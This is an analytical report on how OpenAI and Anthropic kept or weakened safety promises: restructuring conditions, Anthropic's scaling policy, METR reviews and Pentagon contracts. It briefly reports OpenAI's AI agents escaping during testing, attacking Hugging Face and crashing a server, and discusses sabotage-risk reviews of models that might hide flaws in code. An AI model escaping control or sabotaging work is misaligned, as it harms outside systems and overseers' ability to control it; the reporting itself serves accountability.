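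Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, spent more than a year on her review and hired her own lawyers and financial advisers. She represents the beneficiaries of Delaware non-profits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, which the California Department of Justice (2025) published in full. OpenAI had first asked for much looser terms, so its acceptance of these is poor evidence that it wanted them. Unlike a press release, however, the terms can restrain a company that would rather not comply.

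The most important power belongs to the Safety and Security Committee, a group of the non-profit's directors that oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. The committee can order measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even when the model passes the thresholds in OpenAI's own safety framework. A separate contract must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions, and OpenAI must send that contract to Bonta. The committee's power to block a release is in writing, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI never settled in public whether their joint Deployment Safety Board could block one.

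On safety and security issues, the conditions also require the new company's directors to consider only the mission of making sure that AGI benefits humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors get.

The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can remove them. But Not For Private Gain points out that other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The non-profit's board may choose to give up the special class of shares that carries its powers. When the restructuring took effect, every director of the non-profit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If these directors favour the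 company, their right to appoint its board does little to check it, because they would be appointing themselves.

### Who can enforce the conditions

Bonta can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI has accepted that court's authority. The memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing. OpenAI must also give him 21 days' notice before the non-profit agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or the loss of its own right to appoint directors. He can hire experts to examine the change at OpenAI's expense. But the memorandum gives him no veto and sets no fines, so he would have to persuade a judge to stop a change he disliked.

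The memorandum resembles the AGI clause in that its two signatories could agree to loosen it. But one of the memorandum's signatories has a legal duty to the public and nothing to gain from OpenAI's sales. This is an improvement, although it depends on who holds the office and how attentive they are. Jennings and Bonta can each act under their own agreement, which offers some protection if a lenient successor takes office in either state.

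Everyone else can only ask for action. In May 2026 a coalition that includes a branch of the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, wrote to Bonta asking him to check whether the non-profit's structure gave it enough independence before OpenAI sold shares to the public. Outsiders also lack some of the documents they would need to judge the arrangement. OpenAI has not released the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's detailed powers, or explained publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" issue.

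### The record up to late 2026

When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory", telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". There is now a little evidence in Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial, cited in Not For Private Gain (2026). He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more data had held up a release on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

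Kolter's court testimony is the best evidence that any safety body at OpenAI has slowed a product, but it is limited. Not For Private Gain notes that the public does not know when or why the committee used its powers. The committee dates from 2024, so some of the delays may have come before the attorneys general's conditions. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, but that the company attributed the decision to concerns from its own researchers.

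The attack on Hugging Face was a harder test because the agents escaped during testing, when there was no release to halt. Not For Private Gain describes missed chances to intervene. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to a test of the models but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, which the company patched before resuming its cyber tests three days later. The committee's remit covers development as well as release, so it could have demanded stronger precautions, but outsiders do not know whether anyone told it about the earlier problems. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation.

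Part-time directors would struggle to follow events like these without help, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign in September 2026 that the committee had its own staff. The memorandum requires the company to supply whatever people and resources the non-profit reasonably needs, and the non-profit's board decides if the two disagree. If the committee is short of staff, it is therefore hard to blame the company alone, because the non-profit's directors have either not asked for more or not insisted.

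OpenAI has met the condition that is easiest to check. California and Delaware both required it to have, within a year, a second director who serves only on the non-profit's board, and on 9 September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the restructuring, calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the 11 directors still sit on both boards. California's text refers to a "current" director, which on a strict reading meant somebody already on the board in 2025. But Christiano plainly satisfies Delaware's wording, and a newcomer with his background is arguably better for the purpose than an existing director. Outsiders cannot test whether directors follow the rule to consider only the mission, because nobody publishes the directors' reasons.

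Bonta has since shown that he is willing to go to court. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, during a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, which he had relied on to supervise it. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation.

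The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Those laws apply even to companies that have signed no agreement with the state, so on its face the suit does not enforce the 2025 memorandum. But some of the allegations are relevant to it. Bonta claims that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. In the memorandum, OpenAI promised to give his office "timely information about its operations". If he proves the refusal, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it kept that promise.

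## Amazon's investment in Anthropic and the procedures it named

When Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic named three safety procedures: a trust that helps to govern the company, a published safety policy, and tests of new models before release. Nobody required Anthropic to mention these procedures, whereas OpenAI accepted its strictest safety conditions because two attorneys general could have objected to its restructuring.

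### What each company announced

The announcements of Anthropic's earlier cloud deal with Google were much vaguer. In February 2023, Google Cloud (2023) said Anthropic had chosen it as its preferred provider, partly for "shared values around safe and beneficial development of AI". Anthropic said in its own notice that it was eager to build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" systems. Neither company named a step it would take, so these statements can't be tested.

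Seven months later, Amazon and Anthropic published separate texts about their deal. Anthropic's *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* is mostly about chips and customers. In its last paragraphs, Anthropic wrote that Amazon would take a minority stake and that Anthropic's governance would not change. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust would continue to guide the company under a published safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. As part of that policy, Anthropic wrote, "we will conduct pre-deployment tests of new models".

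Amazon's release does not mention the trust, the policy or the tests. Its paragraph on responsibility lists six organisations that both companies worked with, such as the Partnership on AI, and mentions the voluntary commitments they had supported at the White House in July. Amazon promised only that this work would continue. The release ends with a standard legal disclaimer that lists the "reliability, safety, security" of AI among things that are hard to predict.

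Amazon was writing for customers who might buy cloud services, while Anthropic also had to reassure employees who had joined because they worried about AI. Naming the policy was easy for Anthropic, since it had published the first version on 19 September, days before the deal. But Anthropic was also telling Amazon's customers that it might one day hold back a model they wanted to buy. A careless company would have had some reason to leave that out, so Anthropic's post is better evidence of care than Amazon's list of memberships.

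Anthropic also wrote in its post that, as part of the agreement, Amazon was committed to "promoting and implementing safety best practices on Amazon Bedrock", the service through which Amazon's customers use Claude and other companies' models. This sounds like a contract term, but the contract is secret, and Amazon did not repeat the promise in its own release.

In November 2023 Amazon previewed Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock, an optional safety tool that lets customers block chosen topics and filter harmful content. It made the tool generally available the following April. Amazon might well have built it without Anthropic, because businesses don't want their chatbots to embarrass them. The tool also deals mostly with everyday misuse and has little to do with whether a model is too dangerous to offer. "Best practices" could mean almost anything, so the promise can't be tested, though what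 Amazon did is consistent with it.

### Tests before release

The Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, requires stricter safeguards once a model reaches certain capability thresholds. The Amazon post committed Anthropic only to running tests. It did not require Anthropic to publish the results or let anyone else check them, but Anthropic has often done both.

| Models | What Anthropic published | METR's review of the risk report |
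|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | Overviews of its capability tests | None |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | A report on safeguards and a pilot report on sabotage | October 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 (November 2025 to February 2026) | System cards, a sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and a wider risk report | March and May 2026 |
| Models in use on 15 July 2026 | A risk report in August | November 2026 |

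*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by the testing organisation METR, examines Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means a model acting against the wishes of the people it works for, for example by hiding flaws in code it writes.

When it rewrote the policy in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) listed four ways it had fallen short of the old one. Among other things, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced some placeholder tests of how well a model works alone without updating the policy to match. It had also not designed its tests in one area to include the required safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

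The other lapse was more serious because it could make a model look safer than it was. Some tests did not use basic methods for getting a model to perform at its best, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk of greatly underestimating a model's abilities to be low, and it voluntarily disclosed all four lapses, which outsiders would have struggled to discover. But it resolved two of them by relaxing the rule. In the new policy, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six and said it could not yet predict safety margins with confidence.

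The verdict on testing is "kept". The lapses violated details of the policy, but the promise in the post was only that tests would take place, and the published record shows that they did.

However, the tests have become less useful for deciding whether a model is safe, even when a company keeps its promise to run them. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It had a similar problem with the threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It decided that Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but said that ruling it out took judgments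 "more subjective than we would like".

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, along with a special class of stock that lets the trustees elect some of the company's directors. The trust has up to five trustees, none with a financial stake in Anthropic. Their share of the board was to grow to a majority within four years. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees also receive advance notice of some major decisions. Most trusts serve particular beneficiaries, but this one serves a purpose that matches the company's stated aim of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

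The trust has appointed four directors. Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, joined in 2024, and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings joined in 2025. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in 2026. Anthropic's announcement about Liddell did not mention the trust, but in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) concluded by elimination that he must hold one of the seats the trust fills.

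Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026 gave the trust four of the seven board seats, about a year ahead of schedule. The trust lost that majority in May, when Kreps resigned, presumably because of a conflict of interest. The trust could have filled his seat but had not done so by early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. As loops points out, the chief executive breaks ties, so Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the board had split along those lines.

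Anthropic set out the trust's future powers in its application to sell shares to the public, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, but it has no vote on other shareholder matters. The seven co-founders would hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on those matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the filing gives trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who thought a model too dangerous could advise against releasing it or replace directors, but they could not stop the release themselves.

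Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees agree. In 2023, OpenAI's staff had no formal vote but helped to reverse their directors' decision to dismiss Altman. Anthropic's employees would have a formal role in a comparable dispute.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and its membership supports his view. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty. None of the four is best known for work on AI safety, which Anthropic named in 2023 as one of the trustees' fields, though independence may matter more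 than technical knowledge when the trustees must decide whether to defy investors.

Amazon's investment left Anthropic's governance unchanged, as Anthropic had said it would. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon and Google hold stock without ordinary voting rights, so neither can outvote the trust. They may still have influence because Anthropic relies on them for much of its computing power. Microsoft was in a similar position in 2023, when it had no vote on OpenAI's board but supplied the computers OpenAI ran on. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

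The public cannot test whether the trust "guides" Anthropic, because it does not know what advice the trustees give or whether the company follows it. But since April 2026 the policy has required regular briefings for the trust, let the trust request an outside review of a risk report, and given it a veto over the company's choice of reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that the trust had not requested a review of the August report and says it should do so next time "at minimum".

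### How the safety policy changed

The first Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. Anthropic described in detail the levels then within reach and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. This version was in force when Anthropic cited the policy in the Amazon post.

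Version 2.0, from October 2024, made the testing schedule more flexible. Version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, which covers models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Anthropic called the revision minor, but made it in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model. Relaxing the standard just before having to meet it invites the suspicion that Anthropic could not have complied with the earlier version.

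On 24 February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update so far. The old policy specified safeguards for each capability level and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not provide them. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the strictest measures now appear mainly among the recommendations.

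Anthropic added some duties in exchange. It must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering all its deployed models, and explain where its safeguards fall short of its own advice to the industry. In some circumstances, outside experts must review a version of the report with little or no redaction. Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and on which it grades itself. By 2 April it had met two of the goals. One required it only to launch some ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects.

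Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders judged both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This promise is much narrower than the old one.

Anthropic uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet legal requirements such as those of California's SB 53. The policy itself is voluntary, so a promise that appears only there is probably harder to enforce. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it changed a document that it had largely kept outside the new law.

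The verdict on the policy is "weakened". Someone who read the Amazon post in 2023 and looked up the policy would have found a commitment to pause. Anthropic withdrew that commitment after two years and five months and explained why. It had never said in the post that the policy would stay the same, and it describes the policy as a "living document".

### The argument over pausing alone

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by saying that, with AI advancing so fast, he did not think it made sense "to make unilateral commitments" while rivals raced ahead (*Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge*, 2026). Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

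To illustrate this argument with invented numbers, suppose four companies are building similar systems and each adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster. If one of them stops, the chance falls from 4% to 3% at best. If its customers and researchers then move to a rival with weaker safeguards, the chance may not fall at all, and the company loses its influence over the others. A pause would do much more good if it persuaded rivals or governments to act, as Anthropic had hoped in 2023. By 2026, Anthropic had concluded that the US government was prioritizing competitiveness over safety.

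Another of Anthropic's reasons was that the higher levels might be impossible to meet. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that doing so would have defeated their purpose.

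Holden Karnofsky argued for the rewrite from inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky considers the whole strategy of making specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. He joined Anthropic after it had made the commitments. He has conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to pause.

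Critics reply that this was more than an impression. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Other critics recall that Anthropic employees repeatedly told them the policy was binding and invited them to hold the company to it. People may have taken jobs at Anthropic or supported it on that basis.

The critics have the better case on what the promise was worth. Anthropic already had well-funded rivals when it wrote the policy in 2023, so competition was foreseeable and did not excuse the company. A promise to pause helps distinguish careful companies from careless ones mainly because a careless company would hate to honour it when competitors are close. If the promise lapses in exactly that situation, both kinds of company can make it. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the director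 of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute similarly said that the real test of Anthropic's public-benefit mission comes when the public benefit is costly.

Kaplan may still be right that pausing alone would do little good. If so, Anthropic should not have made the commitment, and withdrawing it openly was better than ignoring it. But Anthropic said it was acting before its models reached the higher levels, which is awkward because two weeks earlier it had admitted that it was struggling to show that Opus 4.6 was below one of its thresholds.

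Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing its staff to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months.

### Release pace, staff and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and its successor, Opus 4, fourteen months later. Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6 followed at intervals of two to four months, and by October 2026 the company had also released Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. As with OpenAI, these intervals overstate how much the pace increased, because Anthropic released smaller models between Claude 3 Opus and Opus 4, and some of the later versions were modest updates. The faster pace did not break any promise, and Amazon's announcement gave faster development of Anthropic's models as a purpose of the deal.

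*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Amodei warned that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and called on companies across the industry to slow down. But Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research. This is consistent with version 3.0.

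The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is the best evidence that Anthropic will still hold back a product. In April 2026 the company decided not to sell the model generally, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack software. Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems.

Anthropic lost sales by holding back its strongest model, but fewer than it would have lost in a full pause, because it kept developing new models. The restriction also brought publicity and introduced the model to important customers, so a less careful company might have found it appealing. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The delay was short, about two months, but it gave defenders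 a head start. Anthropic held the model back less than two months after dropping its commitment to pause, so that commitment was evidently not the reason for its caution.

Outsiders know less about Anthropic's safety staff. METR saw internal headcount figures in 2026, but the public has not seen them. In May 2024 the company hired Jan Leike, who had just left OpenAI's Superalignment team. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 came out. In a public letter he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not accuse the company of breaking a particular promise, and he wrote as much about the state of the world as about Anthropic, so his letter is suggestive but not strong evidence.

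*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a hostile account of Anthropic, alleges that the company put secret non-disparagement clauses into severance agreements and backed down only after OpenAI was criticized for a similar practice. If so, silence from other former employees may not mean they were content, and explanations from people who left before mid-2024 are probably incomplete, as they are for OpenAI.

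### METR's access and the August 2026 risk report

Anthropic has let METR look more closely at its work with each review. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It then reviewed the section of the February 2026 risk report about AI systems automating AI research. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had overlooked the important possibility that AI could greatly speed up research, and add to the danger, well before it could do all of the work. METR also doubted whether staff surveys could give reliable estimates of this speedup. Anthropic planned changes to the report in response.

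The next review was much more thorough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on computing, benchmarks and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Version 3.0 of the policy did not require outside review of the models Anthropic had when it adopted that version, so Anthropic had begun inviting METR in before it had to.

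On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

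These numbers matter because the policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in overall AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, if the rate of progress had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its old level, just short of the threshold. If the rate had tripled, AI would have raised it to 2.6 times its old level, well past the threshold. The calculation is rough, partly because the policy compares progress with a different period, 2018 to 2024.

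Anthropic had sounded more certain in its August risk report. In the public version, as quoted by Brinsa, it wrote that AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

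The public sentence could therefore have been true, but it was firmer than Anthropic's internal answer and made the acceleration look smaller than the evidence suggested. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had now met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models.

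Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said that the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say when a redaction affected them, whereas a company that wanted only to hide bad news would have redacted the conclusions too. The public learned that the August report had been too reassuring only because Anthropic had given a critic access to the private version and the right to disagree with it in print.

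## Limits on military use in partnerships with defence agencies

When an AI company sells a model to a defence agency, its safety claims are mostly about how the agency will use the model, often on classified networks the company cannot see. Anthropic and OpenAI both made such claims between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic could show METR its research because it held the records, but it has no such records of what armed forces do with Claude. In February 2026 the Pentagon told AI companies to drop some of their limits on military use or lose its business.

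### From bans to partnerships

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then replaced those words with a narrower ban on using its service to harm people or to develop or use weapons, which allowed armed forces to use it for other purposes. Anthropic never published a blanket ban on military customers, but its usage policy barred the design or use of weapons. In June 2024 it announced exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. The ban on weapons use still applied to those agencies.

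On 7 November 2024 Anthropic announced a partnership with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies. The release, which appears in TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024), offered US intelligence and defence agencies the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's products. It said the partnership "facilitates the responsible application of AI", a statement of values that rules out no particular use.

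OpenAI then announced a partnership on 4 December with Anduril, which makes drones and other military equipment. The two companies promised to "develop and responsibly deploy" AI for national security, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). "Responsibly" is no easier to test here than in Anthropic's release, but the companies also said the work was meant to protect American and allied personnel from attacks by drones and other aircraft, according to the text carried by ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024). Quartz adds that the companies would train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about such threats, partly to "reduce the burden on human operators".

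A system that helps soldiers "respond to potentially lethal aerial threats" is hard to distinguish from part of a weapon, though shooting down a drone is easier to defend than most uses of force because it mostly destroys a machine. OpenAI could not have signed this deal under its original policy, which it changed eleven months earlier. The verdict on its original ban is "weakened".

In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. That February, Google had withdrawn its pledge not to build weapons. OpenAI said every use would have to follow its usage policies, but it could loosen this limit by rewriting the policies, as it had in January 2024. Anthropic announced its contract as a way to advance "responsible AI in defense operations" and said Palantir had already built Claude into "mission workflows on classified networks".

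### What the Pentagon asked and what Anthropic refused

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the dispute public on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that the Pentagon would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models, so Anthropic would have to remove its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. He said neither use had ever been part of Anthropic's contracts with the department.

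He objected to surveillance on principle. The government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore not prevent the surveillance he worried about.

His objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. He defined them as weapons that choose and attack targets without any human involvement. He wrote that current models were not reliable enough for this, but that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon with research to improve them. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying he was "not categorically against" them. Anthropic could therefore drop this limit without breaking its word if it decided that its models had become reliable enough.

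The Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. Amodei refused despite these threats. He pointed out that the last two contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

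President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, blacklisted the company the next day, hours before the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. The formal letter came on 4 March. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) said that the designation applied only when customers used Claude directly in their contracts with the department, and that most customers were therefore unaffected.

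### What the refusal cost, and what it shows

The immediate loss was a contract worth up to $200 million, which is small next to Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power. But Anthropic also lost its place on the classified networks, which it had been the first leading AI company to join. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to move the rest within the month. Defence contractors cannot use Claude for Pentagon work either, and some probably found it simpler to avoid Claude altogether.

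Before February 2026, the two limits had cost Anthropic almost nothing. Amodei wrote that, as far as the company knew, they had not slowed the military's adoption of its models. A careless company could have announced the same limits, but would have dropped them as soon as the customer objected. Anthropic kept them after hearing the threats, knowing roughly what it was risking. Its refusal to drop them is therefore one of the strongest costly signals in any deal between an AI company and a partner.

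Anthropic may have refused for less flattering reasons. It competes for researchers who care about safety, and giving in might have driven some of them away. It may also have expected the courts to overturn the blacklisting. Both considerations reduce the expected harm from refusing, but a company indifferent to the two limits would probably still have given in. The verdict on Anthropic's promise to maintain its two limits is "kept".

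The refusal signals only that Anthropic would hold to those limits, not that it would keep Claude out of warfare. In the same statement, Amodei listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the military's uses of Claude, and called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy. He added that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. The company was also less firm on its other commitments, since two days before the statement it had removed from its safety framework the promise to pause.

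### The court cases

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one designation, as Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. The judge called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that it amounted to unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

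A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from doing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Constantin, she thought Congress wrote the law to address sabotage by hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

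On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon would not have to buy its products again, and it has already replaced most of what it bought.

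### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day of the blacklisting. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, announced three "red lines" and quoted part of the contract. OpenAI amended the surveillance terms on 2 March.

| Use | OpenAI's announced limit | Contract wording published on 28 February | Change on 2 March |
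|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing legal authorities | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| Weapons | No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy "requires human control" | None announced |
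| Automated decisions | No high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores | No high-stakes decisions that already require a person's approval | None announced |

The contract wording is weaker than the announced limits. It lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes", the principle Anthropic had refused to accept. Its clause on weapons applies only where another rule already requires human control, and the Pentagon writes many of those rules. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons calls for testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not ban such weapons.

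OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The part of the contract it published doesn't clearly show this. The directive is cited with its date in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control has no date. The unpublished parts may make this clear.

The March amendment was a real improvement. Amodei had given purchased data as his example of legal but dangerous surveillance, and four days later OpenAI added a term that covered it. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. But the amendment's use of "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leaves room for surveillance that the government could describe as a by-product of something else.

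OpenAI relied more on technology than on the agreement's wording. It would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety filters, and involve engineers and safety researchers with security clearances. It argued that fully autonomous weapons need a model running on the device itself, which the agreement does not allow. This argument is good for a drone that has lost contact with its base, but weaker for a model in a data centre that selects targets and sends them to a weapon over a working connection.

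OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified AI, "including Anthropic's". Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, said OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same compromise that Anthropic rejected. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI accepted weaker wording because it trusted its filters. OpenAI also asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI lab, and opposed the designation of Anthropic.

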